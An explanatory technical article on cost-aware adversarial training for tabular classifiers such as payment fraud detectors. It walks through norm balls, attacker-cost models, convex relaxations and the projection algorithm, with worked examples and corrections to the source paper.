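# Adversarial training with feature-dependent perturbation costs

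## Adversarial training and the limits of a norm

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each example to cause an error, and the model learns from the altered version. The alterations need a limit, because an attacker who could change everything could turn any input into any other. Most research sets that limit with a norm, a mathematical measure of length that treats every feature of the input alike. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) instead limits what the alteration costs the attacker, with a separate cost for each feature and for raising or lowering it. The paper deals with tabular data, which consists of rows with different types of fields, such as a bank's records of card payments.

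A fraud detector might receive this row:

| Amount | Device | Email domain | Card type |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Android phone | epfl.ch | Visa |

Suppose the detector flags a fraudulent payment. The fraudster can change something and try again, so a defender who wants to train against small changes has to decide which changes count as small. Changing the amount from $200 to $201 looks small. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is harder to judge, and switching from Visa to MasterCard has no obvious size.

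Kireev and colleagues assign dollar costs to feature changes in a public dataset of about 600,000 transactions. They put a change of device type at $0.10, because software can fake it, and a change of email domain at $0.20, because somebody has to register the new address. A different type of card costs about $20 on darknet markets. Changing the card type is therefore 200 times as expensive as changing the device type, although each alters a single field. They assign no cost to changing the transaction amount, which they count as the attacker's gain.

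### Training against the worst case

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model until the model gets it wrong, leaving the model itself unchanged. NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. The altered input is called an adversarial example, a term Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) after finding that barely visible changes to a picture could make an image-recognition network mislabel it. They found such changes for every network and every picture they tried.

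Training on such inputs was an obvious response, but finding them was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster method. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the model's loss (the number that training tries to reduce). On images of handwritten digits, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs altered in this way before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, and the error stayed at 86.2% or above. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the training inputs need changes chosen to raise the loss.

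Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as a single optimisation problem, which later work has largely kept:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, written as a list of numbers, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker can add any perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ to the input. The loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on the altered input. The inner maximum represents the attack, and its value is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause on this one example. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this value over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\rho(\theta)$ is that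 average. Training is the outer problem, the defence, and looks for the $\theta$ that makes $\rho(\theta)$ as low as possible.

There is no known formula for the inner maximum for a neural network, so the attack has to search for it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes a short step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the step leaves $\mathcal{S}$, PGD moves to the nearest point in $\mathcal{S}$ before taking the next step. Training then updates the model's parameters on the altered inputs that this search returns.

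A search can miss the worst point, and then the model trains against an attacker who is weaker than the real one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD finds points close to the worst one for images within the set $\mathcal{S}$ they used, but much weaker evidence for other kinds of data and other sets.

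If the loss is small for every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, then no allowed attack fools the model, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ that real attackers make. And if $\mathcal{S}$ contains changes too costly for any attacker to make, training the model to resist them sacrifices useful information.

### Three norm balls

In most of this literature $\mathcal{S}$ is a norm ball: all perturbations whose length is at most a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. Three ways of measuring length are common. Take a row with two numeric fields, the amount in dollars and the age of the customer's account in days, and write a perturbation as $\delta=(\delta_1,\delta_2)$. Then

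$$\|\delta\|_1=|\delta_1|+|\delta_2|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max(|\delta_1|,|\delta_2|).$$

On a plot of $\delta_1$ against $\delta_2$, the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square. With a radius of 10, they disagree about which changes to admit:

| Change | L1 length | L2 length | L-infinity length | Balls that admit it |
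|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and 0 days | 10 | 10 | 10 | all three |
| $6 and 6 days | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | L2, L-infinity |
| $9 and 9 days | 18 | 12.7 | 9 | L-infinity only |

The L-infinity ball limits the change to each feature separately, so an attacker who has changed the amount as much as allowed can still change the account age by its full limit. Under L1, the two features share one limit, so changing one leaves less room to change the other, as money spent on one thing can't be spent on another.

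### Why a table is not a picture

The L-infinity ball has a good justification for images. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier's output should therefore stay the same if every pixel changes by less than that. The argument works because all the features are pixels, with the same unit and meaning, so a single $\varepsilon$ can apply to all of them. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes the fast gradient sign method as controlling the cost of the attack by assuming the same strength at every feature.

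The fields of a table have different units and meanings. If the amount is recorded in cents, the change of $6 and 6 days becomes (600, 6), which is far outside all three balls, even though the fraudster has done the same thing. The usual fix is to rescale each field, for instance by its standard deviation. The choice of unit then no longer matters, but the defender is assuming that one standard deviation of amount is as hard to fake as one standard deviation of account age. The spread of the data can't support that assumption, because it doesn't measure how hard a field is for fraudsters to fake.

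Norms suit categorical features even less, because these features have no numeric values. The standard fix is one-hot encoding, which writes a category as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With two card types, Visa becomes (1, 0) and MasterCard becomes (0, 1). A norm can then measure the swap from Visa to MasterCard. The difference is (−1, 1), which has L1 length 2, L2 length about 1.41 and L-infinity length 1. But every swap between two values of any categorical field has these same three lengths. An L-infinity ball with a radius below 1 excludes every complete swap, and one with radius 1 lets the attacker swap every categorical field at once. An L1 ball of radius 2 lets the attacker make any one swap. None of these balls can allow the ten-cent change of device while excluding the twenty-dollar change of card.

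Every norm also gives a perturbation and its reverse the same length, but attackers often find one direction much easier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

Expense is the main constraint on a fraudster. In work on images, by contrast, researchers want the altered picture to look the same to a person. Kireev and colleagues argue that this requirement is ill-defined for tables and may be irrelevant even if it could be defined. Raising a payment from $200 to $2,000 is an obvious change, but the fraudster gains if the detector misses it. The altered row does not need to stay close to the original in meaning either. Any feasible row that evades the detector and that the attacker can afford is a real threat.

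Visibility may still matter where human analysts review odd-looking payments. The proposed answer is to express the risk of detection in money as well, by deducting the expected loss from getting caught from the attacker's gain. That seems right in principle, though it gives the defender one more quantity to guess. The defender has to guess prices too, but the same is true of the radius of a norm ball, and it is easier to find out what a stolen card sells for than how much L2 distance a fraudster will tolerate.

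### Attacker cost before and after 2013

Models that assign the attacker a cost for each change predate the norm ball in this field. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ has cost $W_i(x_i, x_i')$, which is zero if the feature stays the same, and the total cost is the sum over features. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the message through, and makes it only if the cost is less than the gain from fooling the filter. The model requires that changing a feature through a third value never cost less than changing it directly, but it does not require symmetry. It therefore already allowed increasing a feature to have a different cost from decreasing it.

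In one spam-filtering experiment, adding a word to an email cost the spammer 1 and getting a spam message past the filter was worth 20, so the spammer could add about 20 words before the cost exceeded the gain. An ordinary naive Bayes filter, a simple probabilistic classifier, missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in the test collection when they were unaltered, and all 481 once the spammer added words. A filter that took the spammer's strategy into account missed 93. This recovery assumes that each side knows the other's costs exactly and that the spammer does not expect the filter to adapt.

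Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier, and let the attacker learn about it by sending queries. Their cost function is simpler:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

Here $x^a$ is the version the attacker would ideally send, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit in either direction. The L1 distance is the special case in which every $a_i$ equals 1. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker facing a linear classifier with continuous features can minimize the total cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. A defender who ignores these costs may guard a different feature.

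The paper by Biggio and colleagues first appeared in 2013, as the field was turning from cost models to norms. They still wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort or cost, and left its form to the application. Their attack already took gradient steps and projected back whenever it exceeded the allowed distance. In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues framed the problem for images as finding the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that produces a chosen wrong label. The L-infinity work of 2014 and 2017 followed, and cost models largely fell out of use. This was reasonable for images, since changing one pixel costs the attacker no more than changing another.

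Researchers working on decision trees kept part of the older idea by giving each feature its own limit. Kireev and colleagues object that independent limits ignore the total cost of an attack, which matters to a fraudster with a fixed sum to spend. Like the early papers, they add up costs over features. But where Lowd and Meek looked for the cheapest successful attack, Kireev and colleagues fix a budget and look for the most damaging attack within it. Cost then replaces the norm in the min-max problem, so PGD and adversarial training can still be used, provided someone can work out how to project onto the new set.

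### Pricing the error instead of the change

Despite its similar name, "cost-sensitive robustness" is a different line of work. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) weights classification errors by the harm they do. Its matrix $C$ has a row and a column for every class, and the entry $C_{jj'}$ is the harm to the model's owner when an attacker makes an input of class $j$ pass for class $j'$. A malicious program classified as harmless does more damage than the reverse, so training gives that error more weight. The perturbation itself stays in an ordinary L-infinity ball. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix.

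For the fraud detector, such a matrix would have two relevant entries, one for fraud that passes as honest and one for an honest payment that looks like fraud. Neither entry depends on whether the fraudster changed the phone or the card. Kireev and colleagues cite Zhang and Evans as a notable exception to the habit of treating all adversarial examples as equally important. Kireev and colleagues rank attacks more finely, by assigning a value to each example. A fraudulent payment of $2,000 is worth more to the attacker than one of $200, even though the classifier makes the same type of error on both.

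## The cost model and its continuous relaxation

The cost model changes only one part of the min-max problem, the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. To define the new set, Kireev and colleagues specify which altered rows an attacker can produce and what each one costs.

### Additive costs and feasible changes

Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ be a row with one entry per field, and let $x'$ be the altered row. If $x$ has label $y$, the feasible set $\mathcal{F}(x,y)$ contains every row the attacker could make from $x$ with an unlimited budget. In the experiments, a numeric field that the attacker controls can take any positive value, and a categorical field can take any of its existing values. This rules out a negative income or a card that is half Visa and half MasterCard.

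The cost function $c(x,x')$ is the price of turning $x$ into $x'$. It is zero only if nothing changes, and it adds up over the fields:

$$c(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x_i,x_i')$$

Each $c_i$ can take almost any form, and it doesn't have to be symmetric or grow with the distance $|x_i-x_i'|$. A follow-up paper, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), gives examples of asymmetric costs for a dataset of bank applications. Switching from a paid email address to a free one costs $0.10, while the reverse costs $10. The number of email addresses that a bank has seen on one device can go up for $0.10 but can't go down at any price, because the applicant can't delete the bank's records.

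An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can then reach the rows that are both feasible and affordable:

$$B_\varepsilon(x,y)=\{x'\in\mathcal{F}(x,y)\;:\;c(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}$$

### The assumed prices

Kireev and colleagues set prices for changing features in three datasets. IEEE-CIS contains the card payments from the opening example, HomeCredit covers about 300,000 home loan applicants, and TwitterBot covers about 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots.

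| Dataset | What the attacker changes | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Device type | $0.10 |
| IEEE-CIS | Email domain | $0.20 |
| IEEE-CIS | Card type | $20 |
| HomeCredit | Weekday or hour of the application, email | $0.10 each |
| HomeCredit | Stated income | $1 per extra $1 |
| HomeCredit | Phone details | $10 each |
| HomeCredit | Car ownership, housing, occupation, address mismatches | $100 each |
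| HomeCredit | Education, family status, children | $1,000 each |
| HomeCredit | Outside credit score | $10,000 per manipulation |
| TwitterBot | Likes or retweets per tweet | $0.025 each |
| TwitterBot | The account's tweets or replies | $2 each |

The ordering of these prices is more believable than the amounts. As with the card type, the prices of SIM cards and Twitter accounts come from darknet listings, but others are closer to placeholders. Kireev and colleagues put a fake diploma at $1,000 and a credit-score manipulation at $10,000 "for the sake of an example".

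### Why training needs a larger set

An attacker has to search through combinations of real changes to find the worst row in $B_\varepsilon$. HomeCredit has 28 fields the attacker can modify. Even if each had only two values, there would be about 268 million combinations. Dalvi and colleagues had proved that finding the cheapest successful evasion is NP-hard, even against a naive Bayes filter, because the knapsack problem (packing the most value under a weight limit) reduces to it.

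Kireev and colleagues also have an attack that searches only feasible rows. It treats each row as a node in a graph, links rows that differ in one field, and moves between linked rows using the classifier's scores. Each example takes thousands of queries, or 1 to 10 seconds. That is fast enough for testing a finished model but too slow for training, where one pass over 100,000 rows would take between 28 hours and 12 days, and the IEEE-CIS training runs make 400 passes.

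PGD is much faster, but it can't run on $B_\varepsilon$ because a short gradient step away from Visa doesn't produce MasterCard or any other real card. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace $B_\varepsilon$ with a relaxation, a larger continuous set that is easier to search. They build it in two steps.

1. **Continuous encoding.** A function $\phi$ turns each row into a vector of numbers, $\bar x=\phi(x)$. A relaxed cost $\bar c$ then gives a price to the difference between two vectors. Categories are still isolated points in the new space.
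2. **Convex cover.** The allowed set expands to include the points in between. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and PGD needs this property to return reliably to the nearest allowed point, as the next section explains.

The result is

$$\tilde B_\varepsilon(x,y)=\{\bar x+\delta\;:\;\delta\in\mathbb{R}^d,\ \bar c(\bar x,\bar x+\delta)\le\varepsilon\}$$

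where $d$ is the length of the encoded vector. The perturbations $\delta$ that meet this condition form the cost ball, which takes the place of the norm ball in training.

The relaxed cost has to satisfy one condition, for every affordable row $x'$:

$$\bar c(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\le c(x,x')$$

The relaxed cost of a real change never exceeds its true cost. If $c(x,x')\le\varepsilon$, then $\bar c(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\le c(x,x')\le\varepsilon$, so $\tilde B_\varepsilon$ contains $\phi(x')$ for every $x'$ within the attacker's budget. Since both costs are sums over fields, it is enough to check this inequality one field at a time.

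The highest loss in $\tilde B_\varepsilon$ is therefore at least as high as the highest loss over the real changes. A model with a low loss everywhere in the larger set would be safe against every attack within the budget. Training doesn't prove that a model has this property, because PGD can miss the worst point.

If the relaxed price is too high, some real attacks drop out of training, whereas a price that is too low keeps them all and adds some changes that nobody can afford. Kireev and colleagues therefore tell the defender to look for a lower bound on the attacker's costs.

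### The price of a category

For categorical fields, $\phi$ is the one-hot encoding and the relaxed cost is

$$\bar c_i(\bar x_i,\bar x_i')=\min_{t\ne x_i} c_i(x_i,t)\cdot\tfrac12\,\|\bar x_i-\bar x_i'\|_1$$

The minimum is the cost of the cheapest feasible switch away from the current value. Kireev and colleagues leave the condition $t\ne x_i$ implicit, but without it the minimum would be zero, since keeping the current value is free. A complete switch has L1 length 2, so the factor of one half makes it count as one switch. If a field can take the values a, b, c and d, and the cheapest switch away from b costs $2, then going from b to c has a relaxed cost of ½ · 2 · $2 = $2.

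The containment condition holds because any real switch costs at least as much as the minimum-cost switch. This minimum depends on the starting value, so two-valued fields keep their asymmetry. For example, switching from paid to free email can have a different cost from switching back.

The formula also assigns costs to vectors that don't correspond to any category. Starting from Visa, (1, 0), moving to either the blend (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 0), a card with no type, costs half as much as switching card type.

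### The price of a number

A numeric field usually needs no encoding. Its relaxed cost has one price per unit for raising the value, $c_{j+}$, and another for lowering it, $c_{j-}$. In terms of the perturbation $\delta_j=\bar x_j'-\bar x_j$,

$$\bar c_j=c_{j+}(x)\,[\delta_j]^+ + c_{j-}(x)\,[-\delta_j]^+$$

where $[t]^+$ equals $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms is ever active. Suppose that raising a value costs $2 per unit and lowering it costs $0.50. A budget of $10 then reaches 5 units up or 20 units down. With two such fields, the cost ball is a diamond whose corners lie at unequal distances from the centre. If the two prices of each field are equal, the sum reduces to the cost function of Lowd and Meek, and if every price is 1 it is the L1 norm.

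It is easy to check that this cost is convex. Let $a=c_{j+}$ and $b=c_{j-}$, both positive. For a positive $\delta$ the cost is $a\delta$, and $-b\delta$ is negative. For a negative $\delta$ the cost is $-b\delta$, and $a\delta$ is negative. So in every case

$$f(\delta)=\max(a\delta,\,-b\delta)$$

Now take two perturbations $u$ and $v$ and a blend of them, $\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Then

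$$a\big(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v\big)=\lambda\,au+(1-\lambda)\,av\le\lambda f(u)+(1-\lambda)f(v)$$

and the same inequality holds with $-b$ in place of $a$. The cost of the blend is the larger of the two left-hand sides, so it is at most $\lambda f(u)+(1-\lambda)f(v)$. The categorical cost is a multiple of a norm and satisfies the same inequality, which survives addition over fields. If $u$ and $v$ each cost at most $\varepsilon$ in total, then any blend costs at most $\lambda\varepsilon+(1-\lambda)\varepsilon=\varepsilon$. The cost ball is therefore convex. Positive prices also keep it bounded, since a price of zero would allow unlimited changes in that direction.

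Costs may differ between starting rows, and Kireev and colleagues point out that a direct change can then cost more or less than the same change made in stages. A real attacker would take the cheaper route, so containment holds only if the defender uses the cost of that route.

### One payment, worked through

Take the $200 payment from the opening example. To keep the vectors short, give each categorical field two values:

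| Field | Original | Alternative | Price of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Android (1, 0) | iPhone (0, 1) | $0.10 |
| Email domain | epfl.ch (1, 0) | gmail.com (0, 1) | $0.20 |
| Card | Visa (1, 0) | MasterCard (0, 1) | $20 |

With the amount fixed, switching the device and the email domain costs $0.30, and switching all three fields costs $20.30. The relaxed cost equals the true cost for these complete switches.

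Kireev and colleagues train models with budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30. At the assumed prices, the three smaller budgets allow exactly the same real changes, because each covers the device and the email domain but not the card. The relaxed sets are not the same. Suppose the attack in training switches the device and the email domain completely, then spends what is left on moving the card towards MasterCard:

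| Budget | Real changes within the budget | Left for the card | Card vector in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | device, email or both | $0.70 | (0.965, 0.035) |
| $3 | device, email or both | $2.70 | (0.865, 0.135) |
| $10 | device, email or both | $9.70 | (0.515, 0.485) |
| $30 | any combination | $29.70 | (−0.485, 1.485) |

When the attacker's budget is $10, the model trains against examples whose card type is almost half MasterCard, even though that budget is too small to change the card type. The model therefore loses some of the card type's value for detecting fraud, with no gain in security.

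Fields that are cheap to change can move much further. For $1, the formula allows the device vector to go from (1, 0) to (−9, 10), equivalent to switching the field ten times. The follow-up paper describes the original relaxation as limited to non-negative values, which would rule out the −9 but still allow (0, 19) for the same dollar. Training on such vectors pushes the model to ignore the device type. That is nearly right here, since any fraudster can fake a device for ten cents, but the training attack is still far stronger than any real one. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues tighten the set by requiring the entries of each category vector to add up to 1.

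### Costs that are not linear

For some features, the cost of a change rises with the feature's value. Kireev and colleagues' method can handle a numeric feature's cost if it has the form $K\,|\psi(x)-\psi(x')|$, where $K$ is a constant and $\psi$ is an invertible function. Encoding the feature with $\psi$ makes the cost linear in the encoded value, so the projection works as before.

Their example is credit piggybacking, in which somebody with a good credit record shares it with a stranger for a fee. They assume that scores run up to 1, that the donor has a perfect score, and that each round moves the buyer's score to the average of the two:

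$$x'=\frac{x+1}{2}\quad\text{so that}\quad 1-x'=\frac{1-x}{2}$$

Each round halves the distance to a perfect score. Going from $x$ to $x'$ therefore takes $n=\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$ rounds, and at $C=\$10{,}000$ per round the cost is

$$c(x,x')=C\,\big(\log_2(1-x)-\log_2(1-x')\big)$$

The right encoding is $\phi(x)=\log_2(1-x)$:

| Change in score | Encoded values | Rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
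| 0.5 to 0.75 | −1 to −2 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | −3.32 to −4.32 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | −1 to −4.32 | 3.32 | about $33,200 |

Increases of 0.25 and 0.05 cost the same, so no single price per point could reproduce these costs. Rounds can only be bought whole, so a real attacker who needs 3.32 rounds would pay for four. The relaxed cost is lower than the cost of four rounds, and the relaxed set still contains every perturbation the real attacker can afford.

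Containment is less clear for a falling score. The relaxed cost is $C\,|\phi(x)-\phi(x')|$, so lowering a score from 0.75 to 0.5 also costs $10,000, although an applicant could presumably do it for less by missing a few payments. A separate price for each direction would fix this, but the problem matters only if a lower score could ever help an applicant. Kireev and colleagues concede that the model isn't fully realistic, since they can't know how the agencies compute their scores.

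A shorter example in the same paper appears to contain a mistake. For the cost $K\,|e^x-e^{x'}|$, Kireev and colleagues give the encoding as $\psi^{-1}(x)=\ln(x)$, in both the conference version and the extended one. But here $\psi(x)=e^x$, and the encoded distance matches the cost only if $\phi(x)=e^x$ too. The numbers confirm it:

| Change | True cost | Encoded with exp | Encoded with ln |
|---|---|---|---|
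| 1 to 2 | 4.67 K | 4.67 K | 0.69 K |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.12 K | 0.12 K | 0.69 K |

With the logarithm, the change from 0.1 to 0.2 has almost six times its true cost, which breaks the containment condition. The logarithm turns an encoded value back into the original one, so this is probably a mix-up between encoding and decoding. The mistake doesn't affect the credit-score formula, which correctly uses the cost's own function.

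### What a sum of prices leaves out

The cost model's largest omission is dependence between fields. Kireev and colleagues say they avoid features with mutual dependencies and treat the rest as independent. This is hard to accept entirely for HomeCredit, where six of the listed fields record mismatches between an applicant's registered, home and work addresses, at $100 each. One false registered address could plausibly change four of them. The modelled cost would be $400 even if the forged document cost $100, so the training set would exclude an attack that a real applicant could afford.

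Dependence between features can also make some combinations of values impossible, as when one field is the total of several others. The cost ball still includes these impossible rows, and training the model against them has no benefit. Some attacks on tabular data take these relations into account. One method covered in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, multiplies each gradient by a matrix of zeros and ones to preserve the correlations between features. CaFA, an attack described in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), first makes a cost-aware change and then adjusts the result to satisfy constraints mined from the database.

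Bulk discounts don't fit well either. An encoding can make each extra unit cheaper at high values, but it can't make the unit price depend on how many units the attacker buys, because every row shares the same encoding. Such discounts also tend to make the set of changes the attacker can afford non-convex. If changing a field by $\delta$ costs $\sqrt{|\delta|}$ dollars, an attacker with $2 can change either of two fields by 4. The midpoint between those two options, a change of 2 in each field, costs about $2.83, which exceeds the budget.

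Fixed costs cause a similar problem. Suppose that changing each of two fields requires a $6 setup fee. With $10, the attacker can change either field but not both, so the affordable set is a cross, which isn't convex. If the defender leaves out the fee, the training set of attacks still contains every affordable one, but it also includes combinations the attacker can't afford. A fee that covers many attacks is harder to model, because each row has a separate budget and cost. For example, software that fakes a device works for every later payment, and a stolen card may work for several.

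Finally, the categorical formula gives every switch away from a value the cost of the cheapest such switch. If a gmail.com address costs cents and another domain requires a $50 internet subscription, switching to either has the same relaxed cost. The relaxed set still contains the original one, but the model can no longer use the expensive domain as evidence that a customer is honest. The follow-up paper gives each value a separate cost to avoid this loss.

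## Projecting onto the cost ball

Each PGD step raises the loss a little and may push the perturbation over budget. The attack then projects it onto the nearest perturbation within budget. On the card payments, Kireev and colleagues take 20 steps per example in each of 400 passes over the data, which makes 8,000 projections per payment. If each projection were slow, PGD would lose its advantage over searching through real rows.

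Let $\delta$ be the change that the gradient step proposes, and write $\bar c(u)$ for the relaxed cost of a change $u$. The projection is

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{u}\ \|u-\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(u)\le\varepsilon$$

The distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance between encoded vectors. Prices play no part in it, and only decide which changes are affordable.

Because the cost ball is convex, this problem has exactly one answer. If two different affordable changes were tied for nearest to $\delta$, their midpoint would also be affordable, by convexity, and it would be nearer to $\delta$ than either of them, a contradiction. Without convexity, ties can happen. With the $6 setup fees and $10 budget described earlier, plus $1 per unit of change, the attacker can move either of two fields by up to 4 units, but not both. If the gradient step proposes (5, 5), then (4,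 0) and (0, 4) are equally near, and a tiny difference in the gradient decides which field the attack changes.

### One price per direction

If each of 20 numeric fields has one cost for increases and another for decreases, the cost ball consists of about a million pieces, one for each combination of increases and decreases, and each piece has its own set of costs. Projection would be slow if it required finding the nearest point in every piece.

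The projection can shrink a proposed change to a field or cancel it, but it never turns an increase into a decrease or the reverse, so it only has to search changes whose nonzero entries have the same signs as those of $\delta$. Suppose a change $u$ in the cost ball lowers a field that $\delta$ raises. Replacing that entry of $u$ with zero reduces the cost, since leaving a field alone costs nothing. It also reduces the distance to $\delta$, since zero lies between the old entry and the proposed one. So $u$ is not the nearest change in the ball. The same argument works when $u$ raises a field that $\delta$ lowers, or changes a field that $\delta$ leaves alone.

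The proof that Kireev and colleagues published takes a different route, and it has a gap. Instead of setting the offending entry to zero, they flip its sign. They show that the flipped change is nearer to $\delta$, and conclude that the original can't have been the nearest. But this only follows if the flipped change is affordable, which they don't check. Take the earlier field that costs $2 per unit to raise and $0.50 to lower. Lowering it by 20 units uses up a budget of $10. The flipped change raises it by 20 units and costs $40, so it isn't a candidate at all. (The proof also swaps two terms in its comparison of the squared distances, which looks like a typing error.)

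Flipping an entry's sign is harmless when both directions have the same cost, as in the weighted L1 ball, where each coordinate has a single weight. *Online Sparse System Identification and Signal Reconstruction* (Kopsinis, Slavakis and Theodoridis, 2010) uses the same sign property for that ball. The published argument fails here because the costs are asymmetric. The lemma is still true, and setting the entry to zero instead of flipping its sign repairs the proof without affecting anything that depends on it.

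The sign of each proposed change therefore settles which price applies:

$$w_i=\begin{cases}c_{i+}(x) & \text{for a numeric field with }\delta_i\ge 0\\[2pt] c_{i-}(x) & \text{for a numeric field with }\delta_i<0\\[2pt] \tfrac12\times\text{the field's cheapest switch} & \text{for a one-hot entry}\end{cases}$$

If $\delta$ changes a coordinate in a direction with infinite cost, the projection sets that change to zero and excludes the coordinate from the remaining steps. For the other coordinates, the cost ball and the L1 ball with these weights coincide in the region that contains $\delta$. The projections of $\delta$ onto the two balls both lie in that region, so they are the same point.

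### Shrinking each change

If the proposed change costs no more than $\varepsilon$, it is its own projection. Otherwise some of it has to go. Let $p_i\ge 0$ be the size of the change that remains in coordinate $i$. The aim is to make $\tfrac12\sum_i(p_i-|\delta_i|)^2$ as small as possible while $\sum_i w_ip_i\le\varepsilon$. The standard method, due to Lagrange, is to add a charge $\lambda>0$ for every dollar of spending above the budget:

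$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(p_i-|\delta_i|\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_i w_ip_i-\varepsilon\Big)$$

This expression splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $p_i=|\delta_i|-w_i\lambda$. If that number is negative, the best permitted value is 0. Putting the sign back gives

$$\delta_i^*=\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max\big(|\delta_i|-w_i\lambda,\;0\big)$$

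We choose $\lambda$ so that the total cost equals the budget. Exactly one value does this, because the total cost at $\lambda=0$ is the full cost of the proposal $\delta$, which is over budget, and it falls continuously to zero as $\lambda$ grows. At that value, the added term is zero for $\delta^*$ and zero or negative for every other change within the budget. If one of those changes were nearer to $\delta$, it would make the whole expression smaller than $\delta^*$ does. Since $\delta^*$ minimizes the expression, no change within the budget is nearer to $\delta$.

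Each coordinate shrinks by an amount proportional to its price, because cutting one unit from a change priced at $5 per unit frees five times as much money as cutting one unit from a change priced at $1 per unit. If every price is 1, all coordinates shrink by the same amount, stopping at zero, which is the usual projection onto the L1 ball.

### Finding λ by sorting

If the surviving coordinates were known, $\lambda$ would follow from a line of algebra. Let $S$ be the set of coordinates that don't shrink to zero. Their spending has to equal the budget, so

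$$\sum_{i\in S}w_i\big(|\delta_i|-w_i\lambda\big)=\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i|\delta_i|-\varepsilon}{\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2}$$

Coordinate $i$ becomes zero when $\lambda$ reaches $|\delta_i|/w_i$. Coordinates with smaller ratios become zero first, so the nonzero coordinates are always those with the largest ratios. This leaves only $d$ candidate sets to try instead of $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

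Take three numeric fields and a budget of $4:

| Field | Proposed change | Price per unit | Cost | Size of change ÷ price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | $1 | $3 | 3 |
| B | −2 | $2 | $4 | 1 |
| C | +1 | $5 | $5 | 0.2 |

The proposal costs $12, three times the budget. The fields are already in order of their ratios, so there are three candidates for the set of survivors:

| Fields kept | λ | Consistent? |
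|---|---|---|
| A | (3 − 4) / 1 = −1 | No: B's ratio is above λ, so B should stay |
| A and B | (7 − 4) / 5 = 0.6 | Yes: A and B are above 0.6, C is below |
| A, B and C | (12 − 4) / 30 ≈ 0.27 | No: C's ratio is below λ, so C should go |

With $\lambda=0.6$, the change to A shrinks by 0.6 and the change to B shrinks by 1.2. The change to C is smaller than the 3 it would shrink by, so it becomes 0. The projected change is (2.4, −0.8, 0), and it costs 2.4 + 1.6 = $4.

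If the gradient step raises B by 2 instead of lowering it, and raising B costs $3 per unit, the applicable prices become (1, 3, 5). Keeping A and B gives $\lambda=(9-4)/10=0.5$, and C's ratio of 0.2 is again below $\lambda$. The result is (2.5, 0.5, 0), which also costs $4. B keeps less of its change than before because its price is higher, and ten cents of spending moves from B to A.

Kopsinis and colleagues derive the same procedure geometrically. They ignore the signs and project onto the flat surface where the total cost equals the budget. If any coordinates are zero or negative, they discard them and project again in the smaller space. On the first example, the first round gives sizes of (2.73, 1.47, −0.33). C is negative, so they discard it, and the second round gives (2.4, 0.8). The number of rounds never exceeds the number of coordinates.

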